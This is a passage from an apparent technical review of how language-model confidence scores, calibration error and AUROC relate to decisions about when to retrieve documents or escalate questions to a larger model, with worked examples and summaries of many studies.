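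Most of the damage was among the most confident answers. After three retrievals, Mistral's confidence score was 0.9 or more for 2,293 of the 2,457 questions, and 79% of those answers were right. The map gave these 2,293 answers an average score of 0.56, below the threshold. A separate map for each number of retrievals would address this, but it would still estimate only whether the current answer is right, not whether another retrieval would improve it.

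A recalibrated threshold of 0.7 did not guarantee 70% accuracy. On MuSiQue, the answers the recalibrated gate returned were right only 45.5% of the time for Mistral and 59.5% for Qwen. Chhikara had fitted each map to both datasets together, and three quarters of the questions came from HotpotQA, where the models did much better. The maps therefore probably overestimated how accurate answers with a given stated confidence would be on MuSiQue.

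A threshold can also be stricter than it looks. *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (2026) examines 23,391 answers to mathematics problems. The model's average stated confidence was 0.79, but its accuracy was 0.52. A threshold of 0.7 on the raw confidence keeps 75% of the answers, of which 59% are right. After isotonic recalibration, the same threshold keeps 14%, of which 91% are right. The threshold sets a minimum for each answer, so the average over the answers kept can be much higher. An operator who wanted 70% accuracy across the kept answers could use a lower threshold and keep more of them. The study did not rerun its routing system with the recalibrated scores, so it does not measure the effect on final accuracy.

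### With the threshold tuned again

In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models that moderate content, temperature scaling cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but changed none of the decisions at a given coverage. Because a moderator has only two options, flagging an item or letting it pass, temperature scaling cannot change how items rank by confidence. For every model at 50% coverage, leaving the items with the lowest raw confidence to a human reviewer already worked better than leaving items chosen at random.

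Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026), in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, retuned the threshold after recalibrating. Their gate chose between an accurate but opaque model made of 1,500 decision trees and a single tree that a person can read, and it had to limit how often the single tree was much worse. It did not involve language models. Recalibration cut the gate's calibration error from 0.18 to 0.06 but changed the share of inputs sent to the single tree by at most 2.5 percentage points.

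They argue that recalibration still makes the threshold more stable, but their procedure gives little reason to expect this. It tries each observed score as a threshold and counts the bad substitutions among the inputs at or above it. These counts depend only on the order of the scores, so any change in coverage must come from ties or refitting the gate.

Kotte's experiment appears to be the best evidence that recalibration saves money. He had a model extract details such as the camera and lens from 75,000 searches of a photo management system. The score was the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, averaged over the answer. Recalibration reduced its calibration error from 0.12 to 0.03. The gate reached an F1 of 0.91 at a cost of 2.08 per query, which was 31% less than the 3.02 per query for the large model alone, which reached 0.932.

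Other gates cost more at the same F1. One based on token entropy cost 2.31, and one modelled on an earlier cascade called FrugalGPT cost 2.24. A third, which cost 2.18, used the same raw score as Kotte's gate and set its threshold by conformal prediction, a method with a statistical guarantee. The entropy gate ranks the queries by a different score, so its higher cost is not evidence about calibration.

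The conformal gate cost more than Kotte's, but rounding may hide a small gain in F1. The costs imply that the conformal gate escalated about 58% of the queries and Kotte's about 53%. Escalating a query adds 0.085 to its F1 on average, so escalating another 5% of the queries would raise overall F1 by only about 0.004. Kotte reports F1 to two decimal places, which can hide a difference that small. The two gates may therefore be neighbouring points on the same curve of F1 against cost.

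Kotte does not compare his gate with one that uses the raw score and a threshold tuned for cost. In his ablation, he removes or replaces the recalibration step but reports only the calibration error, not the cost. He also measures that error on the data he used to fit the map, where isotonic regression is bound to do well. His threshold was not ideal either. He reports that the same gate reached a higher F1 at a lower cost, about 0.92 at 2.00 rather than 0.91 at 2.08.

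The 31% saving is also overstated because Kotte counts the cost of only one model per query. The score comes from the small model's answer, so the small model has to run on every query. Including those runs raises the cost to about 2.62 and reduces the saving to 13%. A router that sent 74% of the queries to the large model at random would run only one model per query, reach an F1 of about 0.91, and cost about 2.50, slightly less than the recalibrated gate.

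### When recalibration changes the order

Recalibration can improve a tuned gate if it changes which answers rank highest. Rokon, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRelAnnotator*, provide the cleanest test of this. They built a cascade at Walmart that rates how relevant a product is to a search, on a scale with five classes. A small model answers first, and two larger ones follow if its confidence is too low. If none of the three is confident enough, they vote. The team compared several ways to recalibrate the models' scores, all at half the cost of running the largest model on everything:

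| Recalibration | Calibration error | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.067 | 88.2 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.040 | 88.5 |
| Platt scaling | 0.027 | 88.5 |
| Isotonic regression, one map | 0.012 | 88.5 |
| Histogram binning | 0.010 | 88.5 |
| Isotonic regression, one map per class | 0.017 | 89.1 |

Four of the methods use one map for all the classes, and they have the same accuracy even though their calibration errors differ by a factor of four. Fitting a separate map for each class that a model might predict gave the best accuracy, but not the lowest calibration error. The raw scores were too high for the top and bottom classes and too low for the three in between. Separate maps correct this by moving answers in some classes above answers in others, which a single order-preserving map cannot do.

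Separate maps gained 0.6 points over a single isotonic map, or about 300 more correct ratings among the 50,000 in the test. The gain was statistically significant and brought the cascade slightly above the largest model alone, which scored 88.9%. Training the models for the task had a much larger effect, adding about 20 points over general-purpose models. Rokon and colleagues did not compare the separate maps with separate thresholds on the raw scores, which could produce the same decisions in each class. They refit the maps every quarter because they found that old maps made routing worse without any visible sign of failure.

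Recalibration can also change decisions when a router compares the confidence of two models. In *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026) sort questions into groups by the small model's confidence. For each group, they use a validation set to calculate how far the large model's average confidence exceeds the small model's. The router leaves a question to the small model if it falls in one of the groups with the smallest difference, and the operator decides how many groups to include.

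Recalibration can change which questions a router gives the small model first, even if each model's own scores stay in the same order. Suppose that a router starts with the questions where the large model's score exceeds the small model's by the least. Suppose also that the small model's raw scores average 0.60 in a low-confidence group of questions and 0.90 in a high-confidence group, while the large model's average 0.62 and 0.97. The differences are 0.02 and 0.07, so the router starts with the low-confidence group. If recalibration changes the small model's averages to 0.40 and 0.85 and the large model's to 0.70 and 0.92, the differences become 0.30 and 0.07, and the router starts with the high-confidence group.

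Hao and colleagues tested the method with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters on five datasets covering general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. The recalibrated version was more accurate than the raw version on all five, whatever share of questions the small model answered. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, the small image classifier was already well calibrated, and the two versions performed almost equally well.

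Hao and colleagues also measured how much of the accuracy gap between the small and large models the recalibrated router recovered, averaged over all budgets. Random routing scores 0.5 on this measure. Depending on the recalibration method, the router scored about 0.70 on general knowledge questions, 0.75 to 0.76 on mathematics and 0.66 to 0.69 on programming. A router trained on examples of which model did better scored at most 0.55, 0.62 and 0.59, respectively. They show results for the raw version only in graphs, so it is hard to say how much recalibration helped.

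It is also unclear whether the comparison between models is needed. For a new question, the router uses only the small model's confidence. If the large model's advantage shrinks steadily as that confidence rises, the best policy is a threshold on the small model's raw score. Hao and colleagues did not test such a threshold. Recalibration may therefore have corrected an error caused only by subtracting one miscalibrated score from another. An operator could avoid this error by measuring both models' accuracy in each group, since the validation set already includes the right answers.

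### When calibration is not the only change

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Uncertainty Cascades for Efficient Heterogeneous Model Collaboration*, recalibrate each model with its own temperature. Their cascade accepts the small model's answer if its score is at least as high as the large model's accuracy on a calibration set. Otherwise it also runs the large model, and combines the two outputs if combining them corrected more mistakes than it caused on that set.

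On six multiple-choice datasets, the cascade of 8- and 26-billion-parameter models averaged 70.4% accuracy, compared with 69.1% for the large model alone. It avoided about 47% of the calls to the large model, but the cost fell by only 16% because the small model runs on every question.

These results don't isolate the effect of calibration, because Zhang and colleagues never ran the cascade with raw scores. The closest comparison is a gate that uses the raw gap between the two most likely options and does not combine outputs. It averaged 69.7%, 0.7 points lower, at a slightly higher cost. Combining outputs could account for that whole difference, because always running both models and combining their answers reached 70.8%, 1.7 points above the large model alone.

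Their theory is more informative about calibration. Suppose that help is worth the same on every question and that the operator calculates the threshold from costs. If P is the score and η(P) is the true accuracy of answers with that score, then

average loss from miscalibration ≤ average of |η(P) − P|

where the loss is relative to the best gate that sees only the same score. A small calibration error therefore guarantees a small loss, but a large error need not cause a large one. In the five-group example used earlier to explain thresholds, the calibration error was 0.25 and the loss was only 0.04. The guarantee also says nothing about how useful the score is, since even a constant score can have no loss on this definition.

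Training a model to state better-calibrated confidence can change its answers and how it ranks them by confidence, as well as the scale of the scores. Wang and colleagues added a fine-tuning step for calibration before reinforcement learning and tested the models as the first stage of a cascade for mathematics questions. They chose each escalation threshold so that the cascade would lose at most 1% or 2% in accuracy compared with sending every question to the stronger model. The extra step reduced the share of questions sent to the stronger model by an average of 12.3 percentage points at the 1% limit and 27.7 at the 2% limit. In one case the share fell from 82.9% to 33.3%.

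These gains are much larger than any order-preserving method produced. Wang and colleagues tuned the thresholds, so a change of scale alone could not have caused the gains. The models must have ranked their answers better, answered more questions correctly, or both.

Calibration error is an equally poor guide when an operator has to choose between different scores. Chuang, Sarma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens*, trained small models to follow each answer with a special token that marks it as confident or unconfident, and used the probability of the confident token as the score. They compared this with other scores by finding the share of questions that each had to send to a 70-billion-parameter model to match that model's accuracy. On medical exam questions, three scores from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model had nearly the same calibration error:

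| Score | Calibration error | Share sent to the large model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability after fine-tuning | 0.059 | 80 |
| Confidence token | 0.066 | 40 |
| Stated confidence | 0.069 | 100 |

On school mathematics problems, fine-tuning raised the calibration error of token probability from 0.027 to 0.055, yet the share of questions that had to go to the large model fell from 90% to 70%. Fine-tuning can also improve the small model's answers, so the reduction may not come entirely from a better score.

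## Do scores with higher AUROC lead to better retrieval and escalation?

AUROC should be a better guide to decisions than calibration error, because a gate with a tuned threshold uses only the order of the scores. When experiments compare several escalation scores on the same models, the scores with higher AUROC usually give better results. The connection is much weaker for retrieval, partly because retrieval experiments often compare systems that search in different ways, or gates that retrieve for nearly every question.

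### Thirty-five ways to decide when to retrieve

Moskvoretskii and colleagues measured AUROC and final accuracy for their 35 methods, using one model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and 500 questions from each of six datasets. One passage is usually enough to answer a question from Natural Questions, SQuAD or TriviaQA. The questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA (2Wiki for short), HotpotQA and MuSiQue are multi-hop, which means they need facts from several passages. The researchers counted an answer as right if it contained the reference answer.

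Twenty-seven of the methods use an uncertainty score, such as token entropy, to decide whether to keep the closed-book answer or run one keyword search and have the model answer again. The other eight are published pipelines, most of which can search several times. DRAGIN, for example, searches when the model produces an uncertain token, and builds the query from the words the model attends to most. SeaKR estimates uncertainty from the model's internal states and picks the retrieved passage that reduces it most. The table shows results for some of the methods on three datasets, with AUROC measured on the closed-book answers.

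| Method | Natural Questions: accuracy (%) | AUROC | TriviaQA: accuracy (%) | AUROC | 2Wiki: accuracy (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 44.6 | – | 63.6 | – | 31.8 | – |
| Always retrieve once | 49.6 | – | 61.0 | – | 37.4 | – |
| DRAGIN | 48.0 | 0.57 | 66.6 | 0.52 | 45.6 | 0.46 |
| SeaKR | 40.6 | 0.64 | 65.6 | 0.78 | 39.8 | 0.37 |
| Adaptive-RAG | 49.6 | 0.54 | 62.8 | 0.49 | 45.4 | 0.71 |
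| Lexical similarity of sampled answers | 51.2 | 0.63 | 64.6 | 0.74 | 37.6 | 0.63 |
| Mean token entropy | 49.8 | 0.62 | 65.0 | 0.72 | 37.8 | 0.68 |

DRAGIN had the best accuracy on TriviaQA and 2Wiki, although its AUROC was close to chance on both. SeaKR had the best AUROC on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, but on Natural Questions it was 4 points less accurate than never retrieving.

AUROC and accuracy agree better among the 27 uncertainty scores alone. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues ranked the scores by each measure, averaging the ranks over the six datasets, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.65. They also report a correlation of −0.02 between AUROC and accuracy after normalising both within each dataset. That calculation does not average over datasets first, so chance differences within each dataset weaken the correlation. It also seems to include the pipelines.

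### What the pipelines do differently

Neither DRAGIN nor SeaKR ever used its score to keep a closed-book answer. Moskvoretskii and colleagues report how often each method wrongly classified a question as known or unknown, and on all six datasets the figures for DRAGIN and SeaKR match those of a method that classifies every question as unknown. SeaKR searched an average of 1.00 times per question on each of the three single-hop datasets, and DRAGIN searched two to three times per question on all six datasets.

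SeaKR's score ordered the TriviaQA questions well, with an AUROC of 0.78, but none of them passed the threshold, so the score could not improve the decision whether to retrieve. The team had kept the threshold from SeaKR's original paper because it gave the best results of those they tried.

The accuracy of these pipelines must then depend on how they search and what they do with the results. On 2Wiki, DRAGIN reached 45.6%, about 8 points more than a single search. IRCoT, which searches after each step of the model's reasoning until an answer appears, reached 45.4% without any uncertainty score. Adaptive-RAG, which uses IRCoT for the questions it classifies as hard, also reached 45.4%. Repeated searching is a more likely explanation for these results than self-knowledge.

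### Gates that almost always retrieve

The 27 uncertainty scores make a fairer test because they are all used in the same kind of gate. But every gate retrieved for at least 87% of questions on the multi-hop datasets and at least 92% on SQuAD. On SQuAD, mean token entropy had an AUROC of 0.74, while a score based on a graph of similarities between sampled answers had an AUROC of only 0.57. The gates using these two scores both reached 31.4% accuracy, because the first retrieved for 95% of questions and the second for nearly all of them.

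Retrieving for nearly every question makes sense on SQuAD, where retrieval raised accuracy from 17.6% closed-book to 31.2%. It does not make sense on MuSiQue, where accuracy was 10.6% without retrieval and 10.0% with it. The gates still retrieved for at least 97% of MuSiQue questions because most closed-book answers were wrong, but retrieval does not necessarily fix a wrong answer. The gates' accuracies on MuSiQue ranged from 10.0% to 10.4%, a difference of two questions.

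This leaves Natural Questions and TriviaQA, where the gates retrieved for some questions and not others. From the accuracy of never and always retrieving, we can calculate the expected accuracy of a baseline that retrieves as often as each gate, but at random. For example, accuracy on Natural Questions was 44.6% with no retrieval and 5.0 points higher when always retrieving. The lexical similarity gate retrieved for 58% of questions, so its baseline is 44.6 + 0.58 × 5.0 = 47.5%. The gate reached 51.2%, which is 3.7 points higher.

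| Score | Natural Questions: AUROC | Share retrieved (%) | Gain over random (points) | TriviaQA: AUROC | Share retrieved (%) | Gain over random (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical similarity | 0.63 | 58 | 3.7 | 0.74 | 22 | 1.6 |
| Maximum token entropy | 0.62 | 73 | 2.3 | 0.71 | 22 | 2.0 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.62 | 88 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 30 | 2.2 |
| Entropy weighted by relevance | 0.63 | 79 | 1.4 | 0.73 | 29 | 1.4 |
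| Graph of answer similarities | 0.60 | 81 | 2.5 | 0.71 | 26 | 1.1 |

All ten results are above the random baseline, so the scores seem to help choose which questions to retrieve for. AUROC does not explain which gate gained most, but we would not expect it to when the AUROCs within each dataset differ by only 0.03. The share of questions a gate retrieves for also matters. The gate using mean token entropy on Natural Questions retrieves for 88% of questions, leaving only 12% to answer closed-book.

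Many of the differences in accuracy could also be due to chance. With 500 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points. DRAGIN's lead over the best uncertainty gate on TriviaQA, 66.6% against 66.2%, is two questions. The standard error of the difference between two gates is somewhat smaller, because they return the same answer to most questions. If exactly one of the two gates is right on 20 of the 500 questions, it is about √20/500, or 0.9 points, so a gap of 1 point is still weak evidence.

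The method for turning a score into a decision adds further uncertainty. Moskvoretskii and colleagues fitted five kinds of classifier to each score, from a simple threshold to a small neural network, and reported the one with the best final results. This probably inflates the gains in the table. Choosing the best classifier also affects the rankings. A hybrid of all the scores had an average accuracy rank of 11 with its best classifier, but 26 out of 27 when the team averaged over the classifiers.

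### Moving a gate to a new dataset

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also trained each gate on one dataset and tested it on the others. Answer accuracy changed little, with each score's average change across the datasets ranging from a relative loss of 3.6% to a gain of 0.8%. The gates became much less accurate in some cases at predicting whether the model knew the answer, and never became more accurate. They also tended to retrieve more often.

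The stable answer accuracy is not strong evidence that the gates still worked, because a badly placed threshold can't do much harm if a gate already retrieves for nearly every question. On MuSiQue, the transfer raised accuracy for all 27 scores, by up to 9.6% in relative terms, or about one percentage point. The transferred gates probably kept a few more closed-book answers, which were slightly better than the answers with retrieval on that dataset.

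The verdicts are less accurate on new data because the rule for turning a score into a decision fails to transfer. The drop in accuracy doesn't show that the scores order answers worse there. Most of the scores need no training, so neither the scores nor their AUROC on the new dataset depends on where the gate was fitted.

### Stated confidence from commercial models

Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026), in *Beyond Self-Knowledge*, tested retrieval gates on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, using 500 questions from each of the same six datasets. Each model gave a provisional answer and stated its confidence. The team had used separate questions to choose a confidence threshold for each model. If the model's confidence was below its threshold, the system fetched up to five passages and asked the model again.

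The stated confidence was badly calibrated, with an ECE between 0.43 and 0.53. The gates still had an average F1 of 0.483, compared with 0.467 for always retrieving and 0.401 for never retrieving. A matched random baseline, built from the stored answers of those two fixed policies, scored 0.459. The gates beat this baseline in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.024 on average. This looks like good evidence that the order of the scores is useful even when the scores are badly calibrated.

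The results for GPT-5.5 suggest that much of this gain comes from something other than choosing the right questions. Its gate retrieved for 96% to 100% of the questions in every dataset. On 2Wiki it retrieved for every question, yet its F1 was 0.015 higher than under the policy of always retrieving, so the choice of questions can't explain the difference. Averaged over the six datasets, GPT-5.5 gained 0.016 over always retrieving, the same as the average for all three models. The cause may be the different sequence of prompts, or chance, since GPT-5.5 ran with some randomness in its answers. Sah and colleagues acknowledge that their random baseline does not reproduce the gate's two-step procedure. If the other two models benefited from the procedure as much as GPT-5.5 did, choosing the right questions would account for only about 0.01 of the 0.024 gain.

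They also simulated the gates using only the stored answers from the two fixed policies, which removes the difference in procedure. Among questions with a usable confidence score, Gemini's gate retrieved for 63% and had an F1 of 0.500. Always retrieving gave about the same F1 over all questions. About a third of the searches thus appear to have been unnecessary, and skipping them based on Gemini's confidence did not improve the answers.

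Only 3 of the 18 differences between gated retrieval and always retrieving were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Two favoured gating and one favoured always retrieving. The gates fetched 20% fewer passages but used 28% more tokens, because every question needs an extra call to produce the confidence score.

Sah and colleagues report AUROC for a different target, predicting whether retrieval improves the answer. It was 0.633 for GPT-5.5, 0.606 for Gemini and 0.588 for Claude. Their results for each dataset imply that the average gains over random retrieval were in the opposite order, at about 0.017 for GPT-5.5, 0.025 for Gemini and 0.032 for Claude. GPT-5.5 had the highest AUROC, but its gate retrieved so often that the score could make almost no difference to the decisions.

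### Comparing scores at the same escalation rate

Escalation experiments avoid some of these problems when they compare every score at the same escalation rate. *Confident or Seek Stronger* (Chuang, Yu et al., 2025) compared eight scores this way on 14 datasets, escalating from eight small models (1 to 8 billion parameters) to either Llama 3.1 70B or GPT-4o mini. Three scores had consistently good AUROC: a predictor trained on the small model's internal states, the same kind of predictor trained only on other datasets, and perplexity, which is based on the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. These three were also consistently the best for escalation. Stated confidence did poorly on both.

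This is the clearest support for using AUROC to choose between scores. But the benchmark gives most of its results as graphs and doesn't report a correlation between AUROC and accuracy after escalation, so it doesn't show how much accuracy an operator can expect to gain from a given improvement in AUROC. A score's AUROC can also vary widely between datasets. For the small model Phi-3.5-mini, P(True) worked well on arithmetic problems but failed on commonsense questions.

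In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) report both AUROC and the gain over random escalation. They tested three model families in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu, escalating from a model with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters to one with 3 to 4 billion. The score was the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely options. Their AUROC measures how well a low score identifies errors that the larger model corrects, rather than errors in general.

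| Task | Average AUROC | Gain over random at 50% escalation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Topic classification | 0.705 | 2.5 to 5.6 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.612 | 1.4 to 4.7 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 0.510 | No reliable gain for two families, 1.1 for the third |

The tasks with higher AUROC had larger gains. On the knowledge and reasoning task, the small models were often confident when they were wrong, and only Llama, the family with the highest AUROC (0.544), had a reliable gain. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) found a larger gain of up to nine points on mathematics word problems, where AUROC for detecting the small model's errors was 0.871.

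The gain from escalation depends on the larger model as well as the score. In topic classification, the small Qwen model had an AUROC of 0.801, but the larger one was only 9 points more accurate. The small Gemma model had an AUROC of 0.609, and its larger version was 33 points more accurate. An operator could gain more with Gemma, despite its weaker score, because there are many more errors to correct.

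### A low AUROC can hide a useful score

*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) compared three pairs of commercial models at Khan Academy, an education nonprofit. The models judged whether students' conversations about mathematics met the criteria of a rubric, and expert graders supplied the right answers for 2,100 decisions. The small model in each pair stated its confidence. Burleigh then looked for the cheapest confidence threshold that kept kappa, a measure of agreement with the experts that corrects for chance, within 0.02 of the large model's. No threshold met that target for the Gemini pair, so Burleigh used the one with the highest kappa.

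| Small model | AUROC | ECE | Share escalated (%) | Kappa, small model alone | Kappa, cascade | Kappa, large model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.857 | 0.042 | 7 | 0.783 | 0.802 | 0.819 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.757 | 0.073 | 47 | 0.677 | 0.763 | 0.770 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.678 | 0.097 | 13 | 0.740 | 0.783 | 0.810 |

Only the Gemini cascade was detectably worse than its large model. Burleigh concludes that the quality of the confidence score is what limits a cascade. The order of the AUROCs seems to support this, but the three cascades escalated very different shares of decisions.

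The three cascades outperformed random escalation by similar amounts, although their AUROCs ranged from 0.678 to 0.857. Escalating a random 13% of decisions should close roughly 13% of the gap between Gemini's small and large models, but the Gemini cascade closed 61% of it by escalating the same share. The Claude cascade closed 53% of its gap by escalating 7% of decisions, and the GPT cascade closed 92% by escalating 47%. Each cascade therefore closed between 45 and 50 percentage points more of its gap than random escalation would have. The figure for Claude is especially uncertain because its two models performed so similarly.

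Gemini's stated confidence took only three different values, and most decisions had a value at or near the top. Ties like these pull AUROC towards 0.5, but the few low scores can still be informative. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 answers wrong, and it gives a low score to 10 of the wrong answers and the same high score to the other 90 answers. AUROC is only 0.75, yet a gate that escalates the 10 low-scoring answers escalates only errors. But an operator who wants to escalate more than 10% can't use the score to choose among the rest. Similarly, even a threshold of 0.99 escalated only 13% of decisions in Gemini's cascade, and the remaining scores were too alike to guide further escalation.

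### Scores that need training

The confidence tokens of Chuang and colleagues did well on medical exam questions without having the lowest calibration error. They did even better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where the system had to escalate only 39% of questions to match the large model's accuracy. The confidence token's probability had a low ECE of 0.040, but its cross-entropy, another measure of calibration that heavily penalises confident mistakes, was 11.5, the worst of the five scores. Token probability after ordinary fine-tuning had the best cross-entropy, 0.60, but the system had to escalate 90% of questions to reach the same accuracy.

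Both models had trained on the task, so the comparison with ordinary fine-tuning partly controls for improvements in the small model's answers. The small Llama model with confidence tokens needed to escalate less than the ordinarily fine-tuned one on all four datasets, including elementary science questions (49% against 70%) and school mathematics problems (65% against 70%). Better ranking of right answers above wrong ones is a plausible reason, but Chuang and colleagues do not report the AUROC that would test it.

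The advantage also shrinks when questions differ from those in the model's training data. After training on elementary science questions, the small Llama model had to escalate 70% of MMLU questions, up from 39%. For Mistral, the other small model, the share rose only from 70% to 75%. Llama's increase wipes out most of its gain over ordinary fine-tuning, although the researchers describe the loss as slight.

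Thresholds appear to carry over to new datasets more easily. In *Confident or Seek Stronger*, Chuang and colleagues chose thresholds for each dataset using only questions from the other 13. With both perplexity and the predictor trained on other datasets, the curves of accuracy against escalation rate were close to those from thresholds set on the new dataset. The researchers found that the spread of scores depended mainly on the small model and the scoring method, and very little on the dataset. An operator can therefore use old questions to predict roughly what share of new ones a threshold will escalate. The accuracy of the small model's remaining answers can still change, because the model may be right more or less often even when the spread of scores is similar.

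## Why is not knowing the answer different from benefiting from help?

A self-knowledge score estimates whether the model is right on its own, but help raises accuracy only when it turns a wrong answer into a right one. The helper gets some questions wrong too, often the same ones as the model, and sending those for help takes time and money without improving the answer. A score can therefore be very good at finding wrong answers and still be a poor guide to which questions to send.

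### Benefit, rescue and harm

The benefit of help for one question is correctness with help minus correctness without it. There are four possible outcomes:

| Closed-book answer | Answer with help | Benefit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0 | No change |
| Wrong | Right | +1 | Rescue |
| Right | Wrong | −1 | Harm |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | No change |

The rescue rate is the share of all questions where help turns a wrong answer into a right one, and the harm rate is the share where it turns a right answer into a wrong one. Seeking help on every question changes accuracy by the rescue rate minus the harm rate. In the GPT-3 figures from Mallen and colleagues, retrieval rescued 17% of answers and harmed 10%, so accuracy rose by 7 points. When answers are scored for quality rather than marked right or wrong, as in *RouteLMT* (2026), a translation router, the benefit is the difference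 in quality between the answers with and without help.

*Return or Revise?* (Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a rescue and of a harm. The system drafts an answer, retrieves five Wikipedia passages and can then revise the draft. When asked who wrote the song "Going to Kansas City", the model first named Charlie Christian, then changed its answer to Jerry Leiber and Mike Stoller, the writers named in the top passage. When asked for Henry VIII's second wife, it first correctly answered Anne Boleyn, then switched to Anne of Cleves, even though the top passage described Boleyn as his second wife. Across 25,870 test questions and three search methods, revision rescued 9% to 13% of drafts and harmed about 3%.

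Many cascades escalate a question when the small model is probably wrong. *Signed Rescue Routing* (2026) points out that this rule is right only if the large model never makes a mistake. The paper treats escalation like a medical treatment, to be judged by its effect on the particular case.

Self-knowledge helps predict the effect of help, because help can harm only a right answer and rescue only a wrong one. If help were unlimited and took no time or money, a gate with perfect self-knowledge could get every rescue and avoid every harm by sending all the wrong answers and none of the right ones. But when help is limited or takes time or money, the gate also has to predict which wrong answers the helper would fix.

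### What a gate has to rank

Dong and colleagues showed what a gate's gain over a matched random baseline depends on. Let Z be 1 if the gate sends a question for help and 0 if it doesn't, and let D be the benefit of help. The benefit counts only for the questions that the gate sends, so

accuracy of the gate = closed-book accuracy + average of (Z × D)

The baseline sends the same share of questions at random, so its expected accuracy is

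accuracy of the baseline = closed-book accuracy + (average of Z) × (average of D)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

gain over random = average of (Z × D) − (average of Z) × (average of D) = Cov(Z, D)

This is the covariance between being sent for help and benefiting from it. It is positive if the average benefit is higher for the questions sent than for questions in general, and negative if it is lower.

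Since D is correctness with help minus correctness without it, the covariance splits into two parts:

Cov(Z, D) = Cov(Z, right with help) − Cov(Z, right without help)

With a good self-knowledge score, the gate sends questions that the model gets wrong. This makes the second covariance strongly negative, so subtracting it raises the gain. But the helper also tends to do worse on those questions, which makes the first covariance negative and cancels part of that increase.

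### An example with 100 questions

Suppose a model and its helper both get the same 40 of 100 questions right. Only the helper gets another 30 right, and both get the last 30 wrong. The operator can send at most 30 questions for help. Without help, the model's accuracy is 40%. Sending 30 questions at random corrects 9 answers on average, which raises accuracy to 49%.

Score A ranks every right answer above every wrong one, so its AUROC is 1.0. It gives its lowest scores to the 30 questions that the helper can't answer. The gate sends exactly those questions to the helper, which corrects none of them, so accuracy stays at 40%. If score A instead gives all 60 wrong answers the same score, AUROC is still 1.0, but the gate picks 30 of the 60 at random. On average, the helper corrects 15 of them, so accuracy rises to 55%.

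Score B assigns its lowest value to the 30 questions that the helper would fix and a single higher value to the other 70, so it does not separate the model's right answers from the questions that both the model and the helper get wrong. Of the 40 × 60 = 2,400 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, Score B orders 1,200 correctly and ties the other 1,200. Ties count as half, so its AUROC is 1,800/2,400 = 0.75. The gate sends the 30 lowest-scored questions to the helper, which fixes all of them, and accuracy reaches 70%.

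| Score | AUROC | Accuracy with 30 sent (%) | Gain over random (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, unfixable questions lowest | 1.00 | 40 | −9 |
| A, all wrong answers tied | 1.00 | 55 | +6 |
| B, fixable questions lowest | 0.75 | 70 | +21 |

The identity gives the same result for score B. Every question sent has a benefit of 1, so the average of Z × D is 0.30. Z and D each average 0.30, so the product of their averages is 0.09. The covariance is 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21, which equals 0.70 − 0.49.

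Calibration error would not reveal the difference either. The tied version of score A is perfectly calibrated if it is 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong answers. Score B is perfectly calibrated if it is 0 for the fixable questions and 40/70, or 0.57, for the rest.

### Two AUROCs instead of one

Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, expresses the same split in terms of AUROC. Let p be the share of questions that the model gets right alone and r the share it gets right with help. If a gate sends the lowest-scoring questions first, its gain over random, averaged over every share it could send from none to all, is

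p(1 − p)(AUROC alone − ½) − r(1 − r)(AUROC with help − ½)

"AUROC alone" is the usual statistic. "AUROC with help" measures how well the same score separates the questions the helper gets right from those it gets wrong. A gate needs a high AUROC alone and a low AUROC with help. In the 100-question example, the first version of score A has an AUROC with help of 1.00 and an average gain of 1.5 points. The tied version has an AUROC with help of 0.79 and gains 6 points, while score B has 0.29 and gains 10.5 points.

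Bouchard tested the effect on eight language models with simulated confidence scores. Each score separated its own model's right and wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.90. Bouchard varied how much of the score came from difficulty shared with other models, measured as the error rate of the other seven. In the table, each arrow runs from no shared difficulty to the largest share that still allowed an AUROC of 0.90.

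| Benchmark | AUROC for the later models' answers | Gain over random escalation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.68 → 0.89 | 4.5 → 1.4 |
| TriviaQA | 0.71 → 0.91 | 5.7 → 2.0 |
| MATH | 0.67 → 0.93 | 3.9 → −1.1 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.59 → 0.79 | 3.2 → −1.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 0.64 → 0.89 | 5.3 → −0.1 |

The gain shrank on every benchmark, and on three of them the gate did worse than random escalation, although the AUROC researchers usually report never changed. The simulated scores used the graded answers, so no operator could compute them. Real scores on the same benchmarks had AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.80.

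### The GSM8K experiment

Pishehvar and colleagues measured the two kinds of prediction with real models. They used 250 grade-school math word problems from the GSM8K dataset and two Gemma 3 models, with 1 billion and 12 billion parameters. The small model answered each question ten times. They computed a simple form of semantic entropy from those ten answers and treated the most common one as the model's final answer.

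The small model got 37.2% of the questions right and the large model 48.4%. Based on the published figures, both were right on 71 questions, only the large model on 50, only the small model on 22, and neither on 107. Escalating to the large model could therefore fix only 50 of the small model's 157 mistakes, or about a third.

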